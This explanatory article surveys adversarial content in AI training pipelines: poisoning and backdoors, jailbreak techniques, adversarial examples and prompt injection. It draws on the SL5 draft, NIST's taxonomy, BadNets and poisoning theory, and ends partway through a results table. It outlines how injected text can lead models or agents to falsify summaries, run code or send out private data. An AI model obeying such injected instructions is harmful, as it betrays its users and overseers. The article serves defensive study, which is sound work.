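# Adversarial content in external training data: poisoning, jailbreak strings and adversarial examples in model development

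## How outside data enters model development, and how it can carry an attack

Adversarial content is data that someone has made to attack an AI model. Researchers study it in adversarial machine learning, the field concerned with attacks that exploit how models learn from data. It matters to AI developers because they write so little of their own training material. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, starts as a set of random numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights over trillions of words, mostly from the public web, and then over smaller collections from contractors, public datasets and other models. All of this is external data, meaning anything a developer takes in from outside its own control, at any stage of development. External data can carry several kinds of attack, some of which work without any training.

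### From the crawl to the evaluation set

Most language models start from a crawl, in which a program follows links across the web and stores the pages it finds. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, names Common Crawl, a nonprofit organisation that archives billions of pages, as one of the main sources. Anyone who can publish or edit a web page can therefore put text where a crawler may collect it. Some public datasets create another opening because they are lists of web addresses whose content users download themselves. An attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and change what they serve, as Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

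Extraction software strips menus, scripts and formatting codes from raw pages, deduplication removes copies, and filters discard pages that look like spam. These steps are known as curation, and one well-known result is the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4). Developers run the software, so an outsider normally cannot change it but can still write a page designed to get through it. If the filter is a model that scores pages for quality, the page is also an input to that model.

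In pretraining, the next stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in the curated text. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) lists web crawls, books and articles as the usual sources. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens to make the best use of its computing budget, which is far too much text for people to read. Many developers then add a shorter midtraining stage on denser material. In *ReMiT* (2026), this stage used 50 billion tokens of general web text, code, mathematics and scientific reasoning, so the data came from people who post code and worked solutions as well as people who write ordinary web pages.

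A pretrained model continues text but does not yet reliably answer questions or refuse requests. It learns to do so in the later stages of training, collectively called post-training. In one of these stages, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate thousands to millions of example answers. Developers often gather these from outside contractors. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, raise the possibility that attackers could infiltrate the contractors, but add that researchers have studied the practicality of this less than that of attacks through the web. Developers also reuse examples, which carries over the work of earlier contributors. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026), for instance, used 100,000 pairs of instructions and responses from existing datasets. Someone who writes fine-tuning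 examples has more control than the author of a web page, because they supply both the question and the answer that the model will copy.

Preference data records which of several answers people prefer. In one common method, a reward model learns to predict the human ranking, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. An outside annotator can corrupt preference data by reversing a ranking or submitting a prompt that contains unusual text.

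Newer reinforcement-learning stages replace much of this human judgement with automatic checks. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes an open model post-trained with fine-tuning, DPO and a stage of this kind, which starts from a fine-tuned version of the model. One program compares mathematical answers with a stored solution, and another tests whether an answer obeys formal constraints. Code runs against test cases in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and earns a reward only if it passes every one. An outsider who supplies such tasks can alter the problem, the stored solution or the tests. The scoring rule implies, though no experiment is cited here to show it, that with a single bad test, every correct program that fails it scores zero and only programs that reproduce the error earn a reward. Developers may combine many task sources, and even a trial of 20 training steps in *Priming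 Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) drew on 14 task environments.

Evaluation sets come last and usually don't change a model's weights, but developers use them to judge the model, and an attacker might want to influence that judgement too. Many of these sets are public and some are small. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* reports a fall from 46.1 to 39.3 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where a task counted as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded, and notes that this is a drop of only six tasks out of 89. An attacker who could tamper with six tasks in a set that size could therefore shift the score by about seven points. The tasks also contain text and files that the model reads as it works, so they can carry instructions as well as wrong answers.

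### Poisoned data, jailbreak strings and adversarial examples

Data poisoning means changing or adding training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. For example, an attacker could post on several hundred gardening pages that the invented village of Lower Tansy grew the world's largest marrow. A model trained on those pages may repeat the claim. The attacker could instead plant a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when a particular feature, the trigger, is in the input. To do this, they could put the same odd phrase on each page, followed by gardening advice in rhyme. If the attack worked, the model would answer in rhyme (the payload) when the phrase was in the input and in prose otherwise.

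A jailbreak string is text that makes a trained model ignore its safety training. For example, suppose a developer has trained a model never to insult anyone. If the model reads a web page that asks its reader to play a rude parrot who cannot turn down a request, and then starts insulting people, the page contains a jailbreak string. Vassilev and colleagues group this kind of role-play with other methods that exploit the conflict between a model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse. Another group of methods puts a request into an encoding or an uncommon language that the model can handle but that its safety training did not cover. A search program can also find jailbreak strings by trying changes to a string and keeping those that make the model more likely to comply. Some of the strings found this way work across many requests, and they can carry over from a model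 with public weights to one that the attacker can reach only through an online service.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a trained model misjudges it. The textbook case is a picture, say a photograph of a teapot with tiny changes to its pixels, which an image classifier labels as a tortoise. If $x$ is the photograph and $f$ the classifier, the attacker looks for a change $\delta$ such that

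$$f(x+\delta) \neq f(x), \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,$$

where the second condition means that no pixel value moves by more than a small fixed amount $\varepsilon$. An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate which small changes raise its error fastest. Text offers no such smooth scale, but swapping a few words can play the same part, for instance by getting a quality filter to accept a page of junk.

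*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that take images or sound as well as text, distinguishes jailbreaks from adversarial examples by their output. A jailbreak produces output that the developer has forbidden, while an adversarial example produces output that is wrong. Some attacks are both, such as the survey's examples of pictures whose pixels researchers tuned until a safety-trained model gave harmful answers. Poisoning and jailbreaking can also overlap. Vassilev and colleagues describe a backdoor, planted in human feedback data, that turns a single word into a jailbreak for any request. Poisoning, jailbreak and adversarial example are therefore best treated as names of mechanisms, and one file can use more than one of them.

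### Harm in training, backdoors, and content that needs no learning

Some poison does all its harm through training, so the attacker doesn't need to do anything afterwards. It may make the model worse overall, as when an attacker mislabels training examples, or it may teach the model a single false claim, as in the marrow example. Ordinary tests have a fair chance of detecting broad damage, but a single false claim can go unnoticed until somebody asks about it.

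Training on poisoned data can create a backdoor by linking a trigger to a payload, with no visible effect until an input contains the trigger. Souly and colleagues note that standard evaluations can miss this link because the malicious behaviour appears only under very specific conditions. In their experiments, as few as 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant a backdoor that made the model output gibberish when triggered.

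Jailbreak strings and adversarial examples work on a finished model, without the model having to be trained on them. Vassilev and colleagues trace the underlying weakness in language models to the fact that instructions and data arrive through the same channel. They compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. An attacker can hide instructions in material that a model reads, and the model may follow them as if they came from its user. This is called prompt injection, and the injected text may include a jailbreak string. The instructions can be in a part of a web page that people do not see, or they can send the model to a second page that holds the rest. Researchers have used such instructions to make models falsify summaries, suppress sources, waste time on pointless tasks and forward private data to an outsider.

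In a retrieval system, a finished model looks up documents in a collection before it answers. Vassilev and colleagues call planting a hostile document in that collection "knowledge base poisoning". Despite the name, this is a test-time attack by the definitions above, because the finished model reads the document as input and its weights do not change.

Test-time attacks can also happen before release, because training time and test time describe the state of one model, and a development pipeline contains many models in different states. Developers use finished models to filter crawled pages, rewrite them as cleaner text and grade answers. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, for example, GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, generated components of the reward used to train another model. Any of these finished models can process hostile content long before the new model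 exists, and a test-time attack on one of them can then let a poisoning attack reach the new model. If the wording of a poisoned page also happens to fool a quality filter, the filter misjudges the page at its own test time, the page enters the corpus, and the new model then learns the poison.

Research agents increase the risk from outside text. An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, calling tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter and feeding the results back into its own input. An agent that surveys papers or repairs training code reads outside text and can act on it. An instruction injected into that text could lead the agent to run code, alter an experiment or send files out, even if no one adds the text to a training set.

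| Form | At training time | At test time |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data without a trigger | Lowers quality or installs a false belief | The damage shows in ordinary use; the attacker does nothing further |
| Poisoned data with a backdoor | Links trigger to payload | The payload appears when an input contains the trigger |
| Jailbreak string | No learning needed | Acts when a finished model reads it, including a grader, rewriter or agent in the pipeline |
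| Adversarial example | No learning needed | Acts when a finished model judges it, including a data filter |

The table gives the typical case. A jailbreak string in a web crawl also becomes training text if no filter removes it, and what a model learns from it has to be tested by experiment.

### Two ways of classifying the attacks

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, preliminary draft, version 0.1, March 2026) groups poisoned training data, jailbreak attempts and adversarial examples under the heading "adversarial content". SL5 stands for Security Level 5, a term from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. It is the highest security level in that report (Nevo, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*).

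The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025. Its page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes it as a project inside a 501(c)(3), an American tax-exempt non-profit, that works with people from AI laboratories, chip companies, data centres and national security. The draft's acknowledgements include OpenAI's chief information security officer, a deputy chief information security officer at Anthropic and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, with a warning that being listed does not imply endorsement of the whole text.

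In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues plan for about the strongest adversary possible, the world's most capable cyber institutions running their top-priority operations. They liken such an operation to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and the backing of a state. Their main use case is a laboratory that is close to automating its own AI research. A rival state would have reason both to steal from such a laboratory and to sabotage its work. The laboratory's inputs are among the assets to protect because someone could use them to poison or backdoor a model. The draft is a plan for a worst case, not an estimate of how often anyone attacks training data today, and it concentrates on measures that take years to prepare.

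That plan treats external data as a supply-chain problem, comparable to the supply of hardware components. Its threat diagram shows attacks that arrive in external data and activate at either training time or test time. It calls for screening everything that a model might take as input, including evaluation data, code and configuration files, whatever its intended use. It gives particular attention to inputs aimed at LLM-based code review. A laboratory that relies on a model to check its code exposes that model, which is part of its own pipeline, to outsiders' code that may be written to manipulate it.

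NIST's taxonomy (Vassilev et al., March 2025 edition) separates the attacks that SL5 groups together. It first divides predictive AI, such as classifiers, from generative AI, such as language models, and then sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Adversarial examples fall mainly under evasion attacks on predictive AI. Poisoning appears under both kinds of AI, and for generative models it counts as a supply-chain attack. A jailbreak is by definition a direct prompting attack, in which the attacker is the system's own user.

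That last definition fits badly with external data, where the attacker is never the user. If a stranger leaves a jailbreak string in a document and a developer's model reads it, NIST calls this indirect prompt injection, and Vassilev and colleagues list jailbreaking as one technique for it. The SL5 draft's three-item list has no separate entry for prompt injection, so a reader who took its "jailbreak attempts" in NIST's strict sense would leave out hidden instructions altogether. The drafters almost certainly don't intend this, given their worry about code review. The SL5 grouping is still more useful to a security team deciding whether to admit a file, because nobody at that point can be sure which models will read the file or whether it will end up in training. The NIST scheme is better for working out what an attacker would need.

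NIST distinguishes four goals of an attack. An attack on availability makes the system useless or slow, and the gibberish backdoor is an example. An attack on integrity makes the system produce what the attacker wants, such as insecure code from a coding assistant. An attack on privacy extracts private data or details of the model. Misuse, which is specific to generative AI, means getting around the developer's restrictions on the model's output. Thiergart and colleagues add consequences particular to a laboratory that uses its own models for research and security engineering: sabotaged experiments, stolen models and security work that no one can trust.

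Someone who attacks through external data needs one of two capabilities. NIST calls them training data control, the ability to insert or modify some training samples, and resource control, the ability to change documents or web pages that a finished model will take in. Neither requires a login to the developer's systems. An attacker who can also query the model or access its weights can test and refine the content beforehand.

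An attacker's knowledge of a system varies separately from their access to it. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, a black-box attacker can at most send queries and see answers, and a gray-box attacker falls anywhere in between. Published training recipes give outsiders more of this knowledge. For example, the release of *Apertus 1.5* includes the configuration of its reinforcement-learning data mixture, which would help an attacker choose what to target. Defenders can use the same information to decide what to check, and *From Tokens To Agents* describes the few fully open projects as extremely valuable for studying how training data shapes a model's behaviour.

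In NIST's account of predictive AI, backdoors are the only attacks that require control over both training data and test data, because someone has to present the trigger. A laboratory built to the SL5 draft would run its models on a network with no outside connections, so an outsider could not type the trigger in. The trigger would have to arrive in a later batch of external data, come through an insider, or be ordinary enough to appear without the attacker's help. The last option is plausible, since Li and colleagues list whole sentences and even writing styles among the triggers that researchers have used.

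## Why training data is compared with hardware components

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues compares external data with hardware components because both are critical inputs to AI development and both can carry an attack that someone upstream has embedded. Like outside text, accelerators (the specialised chips used for training) come from makers that the laboratory did not supervise and are too complex to examine completely.

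They also warn that correlated attacks on software and training data could amplify each other, though they do not work through an example. Suppose a laboratory has a model review outside code before anyone runs it. An attacker might poison the model's training data so that it approves any code containing a certain odd comment, then put that comment beside a flaw in a public software library. The poisoned text would have no effect until the model reviewed such code, and without the poisoning a reviewer might catch the flaw. If separate teams screened the data and the software, each could see little wrong with its half of the attack.

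However, the draft's rules put hardware under supply-chain controls from a NIST guide, and data under rules on information flow, which require a laboratory to isolate and screen the data. Going through the hardware controls shows which ones a developer could also use on data.

### Hardware trojans and backdoors

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuitry made during design or manufacture. It is often a small extra circuit that stays dormant until a rare condition, the trigger, activates its payload. For example, a vending machine's chip might release free crisps when a customer presses a certain long sequence of buttons. An inspector who pays for crisps and receives them has no reason to suspect anything, and trying every sequence quickly becomes impractical as sequences get longer. If the trigger is a single 64-bit number, there are about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ candidates,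 and a tester who tried a billion a second would need almost 600 years to try them all.

| | Hardware trojan | Backdoor learned from data |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | Design or manufacture of the chip | Poisoned training data |
| Dormant part | An extra or altered circuit | Weights that respond to the trigger |
| Trigger | A rare signal or sequence of signals | An odd phrase, an image patch, a writing style |
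| Payload | Leaks a key or switches off a security check | Gives a wrong label or writes insecure code |
| Ordinary testing | The chip works as specified | The model scores normally |

Poisoned training data and trojaned hardware differ most in how the dormant mechanism arises. A trojan circuit is already on the chip at delivery, whereas the developer's own training run builds the mechanism from the poisoned pages. A poisoned dataset is therefore closer to a tampered blueprint than to a tampered chip. Someone inspecting the data can look only for the content that would produce the mechanism, because the mechanism does not exist yet. The attacker also has less control than someone inside a chip factory, since a filter may drop the pages, or later training may weaken what the model learned from them.

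### *BadNets* and the model supply chain

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, gave an early account of this risk in machine learning. They coined the term "model supply chain", by analogy with physical products, for the process of finding, downloading and retraining models made by others. In their scenarios, a user either pays an outside company to train a neural network or downloads a trained one, then measures its accuracy on test data the attacker has never seen and rejects it if the score is too low.

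The first experiment used a network that reads handwritten digits. The researchers added copies of training images with a small bright mark in the corner and, in one version, labelled each marked digit as the next one up, so that a marked 3 was labelled 4. The resulting network gave the attacker's answer on more than 99 per cent of marked digits. It misread 0.48 per cent of ordinary digits, against 0.50 per cent for a network trained without the marked images, so a buyer choosing by accuracy on ordinary digits would have picked the backdoored network.

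They then trained a detector of American traffic signs to classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when it had a small sticker on it. This worked on 90 to 94 per cent of stop signs, depending on the sticker, while average accuracy on clean signs stayed within three points of the 90 per cent achieved by a network trained without the attack. When they put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence. In a related version of the detector, they found a counterpart to the trojan's dormant circuit in three groups of late-layer neurons that became active only when the sticker was present.

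The backdoor also survived retraining. The researchers retrained the backdoored American network on clean Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. It then scored 74.9 per cent on ordinary Swedish signs, compared with 72.7 per cent for a network retrained from a clean American one. On signs with the sticker, its score fell to 61.6 per cent, compared with 70.2 per cent for the clean network.

Gu and colleagues gave their attacker far more power than an outside author has. Their attacker trained the model and could change the learning algorithm's settings or even set weights by hand, and the researchers had to adjust the settings in some of the digit experiments. They also reported success with "only" 10 per cent of the digit training set poisoned, but no outside author could expect to write a tenth of the web. *BadNets* is therefore good evidence that a backdoor can pass a buyer's acceptance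 test, but weaker evidence that someone who supplies only data could plant one. The 250-document result of Souly and colleagues is more direct evidence about what a data supplier could do.

### Supplier lists, contracts and tamper checks

The hardware controls come from NIST's *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (2022), or SP 800-161. One is an inventory of direct suppliers that records what each one provides, how critical it is, and under which contract. A developer can easily keep such a list of the companies that write its fine-tuning examples. For a web crawl, the list might contain a single entry, Common Crawl, and so meet the requirement while omitting everyone who wrote the pages. These writers are very numerous and mostly anonymous. The Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (2026), at Oxford, also distinguishes tangible assets such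 as hardware from dynamic entities such as data flows. Web pages are dynamic in this sense, since a page's text can change between crawls while its address stays the same.

NIST also suggests lists of qualified bidders and manufacturers, so that buyers can avoid counterfeits by using authorised suppliers. The nearest equivalent for data is a list of approved publishers. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in supply-chain guidance issued with agencies from seven other countries, recommends trusted and reputable data providers where possible. An approved list suits a fine-tuning set of a few thousand examples, but pretraining needs trillions of words, which a list short enough to vet may not supply. Approval also applies to a whole site, while the text on a forum or a wiki comes from anyone who chooses to contribute.

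Under what NIST calls flow-down, a buyer's contracts oblige its main contractors to impose the same security requirements on their subcontractors, and the buyer investigates suppliers as far as the fourth or fifth tier. This approach carries over well to annotation, where a developer may hire a firm that subcontracts to another firm, which hires the people who write the answers. The developer could require each firm to check its workers' identities and record who wrote which example. Flow-down doesn't work for pages crawled from the open web, because their authors have no contract with the developer.

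Tamper and counterfeit checks fail for a different reason. NIST asks buyers to inspect critical components before use and periodically afterwards, and to scan them for counterfeits. For accelerators, Thiergart and colleagues list X-ray examination, materials analysis and electrical testing. These checks all compare the part that arrived with the genuine part. A cryptographic hash can do the same for a dataset by confirming that the file a developer received is the file the source published. The Australian Cyber Security Centre points out that this check does not cover changes made before publication. A page written by a hostile author therefore passes, because it is authentic.

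Provenance, the record of where something came from and who has handled it, is more useful. NIST already calls for provenance records for systems, components and "associated data". Once someone has found a poisoned document, the developer can use these records to find and remove everything else from the same source, though they cannot prove that an author was honest.

### Acceptance tests and a sampling example

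Thiergart and colleagues propose that a laboratory test a sample of its accelerators before accepting a delivery. The tests check, for instance, that the host computer cannot access the chip's memory and that the chip rejects unsigned code. Each test has a right answer because the chip has a specification, whereas nobody has specified what a page of training text should contain, and innocent pages are full of mistakes and odd phrases. A developer can run tests with right answers on the finished model, but by then training has happened, and the backdoored networks in *BadNets* passed such tests.

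The harm may also come from many documents together. A single page that credits Lower Tansy with the world's largest marrow looks like a mistake or local boasting, and an inspector could reasonably approve it. It takes many such pages to teach a model the claim. Thiergart and colleagues describe a similar problem in hardware, which they call a composition attack, where someone steals data by combining operations that a chip permits individually. One remedy they consider is to let the chip run operations only in an approved sequence. This remedy would not work for training data, because no one could list the approved combinations of web pages.

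Even if an inspector could recognise a poisoned document at sight, sampling would rarely turn one up. If a share $p$ of the items is bad and the inspector examines $n$ of them at random, the chance of finding at least one bad item is approximately

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n .$$

If 1 per cent of a delivery of 10,000 accelerators have a broken security check, testing 300 of them gives about a 95 per cent chance of catching the problem ($1-0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$). A corpus of one billion documents might contain 250 poisoned ones, the number that was enough in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. The poisoned fraction is then $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$, and reading 300 documents gives about a 1 in 13,000 chance of finding one. To reach 95 per cent, inspectors would have to read about 12 million documents. At a minute each, that is 200,000 hours, or a year's work for 100 people. If the corpus grew to ten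 billion documents and the attacker added nothing, inspectors would have to read ten times as many documents for the same chance.

Sampling has limits in hardware too. If someone altered a chip's design, every chip in the delivery contains the trojan and may pass the functional tests. But because the chips share a design, a laboratory that suspects this can take one apart and learn something about the others, whereas an inspector who reads one clean web page learns almost nothing about the next.

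### Whether more suppliers make an attack harder

NIST advises enterprises to diversify their suppliers, particularly for critical products, so that they do not depend on a single one. In some hardware, using different suppliers also makes an attack harder. Thiergart and colleagues want links between a laboratory's sites to pass through two encryption devices in a row, each from a different supplier, so that an attacker who has compromised one still has to get past the other. Training data usually lacks this protection because developers pool their sources in one corpus and the model learns from all of them, so an attacker needs to compromise only one source.

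Whether using more suppliers makes a corpus safer depends on whether an attack relies on the poison rate, the share of the data that is poisoned, or the poison count, the number of poisoned documents. If the rate matters, diversity helps, since a supplier of one tenth of the corpus can poison at most one tenth of it. If the count matters more, as Souly and colleagues found for the backdoors they tested, the attacker's 250 documents fit easily into even a thousandth of a large corpus, and each new supplier may just give attackers another way to insert poisoned data. If every supplier independently has a 2 per cent chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised rises to 18 per cent with ten suppliers and 64 per cent with fifty.

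This is an inference, and the 2 per cent figure is invented. Souly and colleagues did not compare sourcing strategies, and an attack that must outweigh truthful text on the same subject could still become harder as the number of honest sources grows. Using several suppliers also still means that losing one does not stop the work.

A developer can recover some of the protection of the two encryption devices by keeping data sources separate. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes ensemble methods, where developers train several models on different datasets or subsets and compare their outputs. If one dataset is poisoned, the model trained on it may stand out. This can reveal a backdoor only if the inputs used for the comparison happen to include the trigger, which the developer does not know. The agency warns that ensembles are complex and need more resources, which is a serious objection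 when a single training run is already very expensive.

### Where data is easier to handle than chips

A program can scan every document in a corpus without damaging any of them, so a developer need not rely on samples, although the result is only as good as the detector. A laboratory that scrapped one accelerator in ten on suspicion would soon run out of money, but a developer with more web text than it can use might discard a tenth of it with little effect. The developer can therefore accept many more false alarms when screening plentiful text. Discarding a tenth of the pages in a rare language, or of a small set of expert answers, would do more harm.

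Developers can also rewrite a document and keep most of its value, which they can't really do with a finished chip. If a model paraphrases a page, it may remove an odd phrase that was meant to act as a trigger. However, a faithful paraphrase would keep the false claim about the marrow, and the paraphrasing model would itself have to process the hostile text. Developers can also recheck stored data. Thiergart and colleagues want laboratories to record which version of a detector checked which data, so that they can scan the data again when detectors improve.

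Most of these advantages end when training begins. A technician can replace a bad accelerator, but deleting a poisoned document from the corpus after training leaves whatever the model learned from it in the weights. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without the document, at the full cost of the run.

### Data as software, as malicious code and as a component

Software is a closer comparison for some data. *Same same but also different* (Chuvakin, 2025), written for Google Cloud, finds AI supply chains more intricate and opaque than those of traditional software. Programmers build on dependencies, outside packages that each have a name, a version and a maintainer. A dataset in a public repository has all three, so a developer can lock the version, check a digital signature and enter the dataset in a bill of materials, a list of everything that went into a product. Gu and colleagues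 likewise drew their remedies for the model supply chain from software security. Crawled pages fit the comparison badly because few have versions or signatures. Models are also harder to repair than software. A programmer can often trace a fault to a line in a dependency and fix it there, but the Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes a model's knowledge as distributed across countless weighted connections, with no single place to look.

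In a later chapter of their draft, Thiergart and colleagues also compare adversarial content to malicious code, which brings in the routines of antivirus work: updating detectors regularly, issuing alerts, handling false positives and studying captured samples. This comparison fits jailbreak strings and injected instructions rather well, since a researcher can test them on an isolated model, much as an analyst runs a virus on an isolated computer. It fits poisoned training data less well, because the effect of that data may appear only after training, in combination with other pages.

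A third approach starts from the data that an AI developer already holds. In *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, a brief for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Sherman (2025) identifies seven data components: training data, testing data, models, model architectures, weights, application programming interfaces (APIs) and software development kits (SDKs). He suggests three ways to match them with existing security practice, which are to ask whether the data is in storage, in transit or in use, which threat actors are likely to want it, or who supplied it. He finds that established measures such as encryption, access controls and continuous monitoring already address many of the risks, and warns against treating everything about AI as new.

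Sherman names two exceptions, poisoned training data and backdoors in neural networks. Encryption and access controls keep intruders away from data, but they don't stop a developer from collecting a poisoned web page. He recommends research on filtering training data and testing how networks behave, along with a "Know Your Supplier" policy. That policy has the same limitation as NIST's supplier inventory when the supplier is an anonymous author on the web. His framework is most useful for protecting data after it has been collected, and for reminding policymakers that test data and weights also need protection.

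Official and industry bodies now routinely include data in the AI supply chain. The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists training data alongside models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services, in guidance first published in October 2025 and updated in March 2026. Partners on the guidance include the US National Security Agency and the cyber security agencies of Britain, Canada and Japan. An earlier guide from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), published in May of that year, names the data supply chain as a risk from the design stage onwards. NIST is adapting its general security controls for AI, and the new versions will treat training data, test data and model weights as system components. *Development-time threats*, from the software security non-profit OWASP, counts data among the elements that AI adds to a supply chain.

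The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, describes two ways an attacker could poison training data through the supply chain. The attacker could manipulate the data directly, or place malicious content on web pages that a crawler will later collect. Unlike most attacks on hardware, the second method doesn't require breaking into a supplier.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's list includes both hardware and data, but its advice on them differs. For hardware, it tells organisations to follow existing security practice, including signed firmware, verified start-up and separate management networks. For outside data, it recommends quarantine on dedicated, isolated systems and automated tests for malicious content and poisoning before the data moves to internal systems. It also says that prevention often works better than detection for data risks, and that poisoning is hard to detect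 in large and complex datasets, especially when the data was compromised at its source.

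## What theory says about poisoning and its detection

Poison is hard to find partly because web corpora are so large, and faster tools may reduce that difficulty. Some difficulty would remain even with the best possible tools, and theorists have tried to prove how much. They mostly study learners far simpler than a language model, because proofs about simple learners are feasible, so their results rest on assumptions. At least one of these assumptions usually fails for a model trained on web text.

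### Poisoning as a two-level problem

In a poisoning attack, the attacker chooses data and the developer's training run then chooses weights. Let $D$ be the clean training set, $P$ the attacker's items, $m$ the largest number of items the attacker can place, and $\theta$ the model's weights. The loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ measures how badly a model with weights $\theta$ does on an item $z$, and $A(\theta)$ measures how well that model serves the attacker. The attacker's problem is

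$$\max_{|P|\le m} A(\theta_P), \qquad \theta_P=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{z\in D\cup P}\ell(z;\theta).$$

The formula on the right describes training, where $\theta_P$ is the set of weights that gives the lowest total loss on the clean and poisoned items together. On the left, the attacker looks for the poison that leads to the weights scoring highest on $A$. Mathematicians call this a bilevel problem because one optimisation sits inside another.

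Different attacks need different choices of $A$. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) uses one formula for both general sabotage and attacks on chosen cases, changing only the inputs on which the attacker measures success. For a backdoor, $A$ could be the share of triggered inputs that produce the payload. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) treats a simple classifier and sets $A$ to the loss on clean data alone, while the developer unknowingly minimises a loss that includes the poison.

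An adversarial example is a one-level problem because the weights are fixed:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big((x+\delta,\,y);\,\theta\big).$$

Here $y$ is the correct label of the input $x$, and $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ are again the attacker's change and the limit on it. An attacker who has the weights can optimize $\delta$ directly, whereas a poisoner would need a new training run to test each candidate $P$. According to the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), early attacks worked only on models simple enough for the attacker to solve the inner problem exactly. For neural networks, researchers approximate training with a few steps and backpropagate through them to improve the poison.

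An outsider who attacks a web-trained language model knows neither $D$ nor the full training procedure, and cannot afford trial runs. The attacker will therefore not find the strongest possible attack, which the formula describes, but a cruder one may still work.

### A mean, a median and one giant marrow

Suppose a learner estimates the typical weight of a marrow from nine honest reports of 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 kilograms. The mean and the median are both 10. An attacker adds one report of 1,010 kilograms. The mean rises to 110 and the median to 10.5.

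Both estimates come from a training rule of the kind above. The mean minimises the sum of squared errors, and the median minimises the sum of absolute errors. To move the mean of $n$ reports from $\mu$ to $\mu+\Delta$, the attacker submits a single report of $\mu+(n+1)\Delta$. If there are more honest reports, one false report is still enough, but it has to be more extreme. The median is much harder to move. Even eight reports of 1,010 kilograms would leave it at 14, an honest value. A ninth would move it halfway from 14 to 1,010.

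A single item can corrupt some classifiers, just as it can corrupt a mean. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, prove that one poisoned item can install a backdoor in linear models and in a common type of neural network. The attacker needs to know the size of the training set, some training settings and limits on the data's range, but none of the individual items. For a linear classifier, the theorem requires the poisoned item's vector length to exceed roughly $n\tau R$, where $n$ is the number of clean items, $R$ is the maximum length of a clean item, and $\tau$ limits how closely clean items align with the poisoned one. With a million clean items and $\tau=0.01$, the poisoned item would have to be roughly 10,000 times the maximum length of a clean item. In tests on real datasets, the attack succeeded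 with much shorter items than the theorem requires. Peinemann and colleagues did not examine whether a filter would detect the poisoned item.

The assumption that an attacker can make one item as large as necessary fails for language models. A web page consists of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, developers cut long pages into pieces, and they commonly cap the size of each update to the weights. An attacker therefore has to repeat the poisoned content instead of relying on one extreme item.

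### Partition voting

*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) shows that finding the smallest number of poisoned items that would change a model's answer is NP-complete, even for linear classifiers and an attacker who can change only labels. No known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Certified defences instead prove that some number of poisoned items cannot change a given answer, although the true limit may be higher.

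Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtain such a certificate by voting. They divide the training set into $k$ parts, using a rule that depends only on each item's own content. They train one model on each part, and the class with the most votes becomes the answer. An inserted item lands in one part and so can affect one model. At worst, that model switches from the winning class to the runner-up, which takes a vote from one and gives it to the other, so the gap shrinks by two. If the winner has $v_1$ votes and the runner-up $v_2$, the answer is safe from

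$$m=\left\lfloor\frac{v_1-v_2}{2}\right\rfloor$$

inserted items, where the brackets mean rounding down. If a tie would go to the runner-up, one first subtracts 1 from the gap. Altering an existing item counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the altered version may land in a different part.

Suppose 50 models vote on a photograph, 34 for "marrow" and 16 for "cucumber". The gap is 18, so no nine inserted items can change the answer, provided ties go to "marrow". This guarantee doesn't depend on finding the poison or knowing what it looks like. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that it also covers backdoors, provided the trigger would not have caused a wrong answer without poisoning.

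More parts allow a larger gap but leave each model with less data. The results of Levine and Feizi show this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes:

| Dataset (training images) | Parts | Insertions or deletions tolerated for half the test images | Accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (60,000) | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% | 77.0% |
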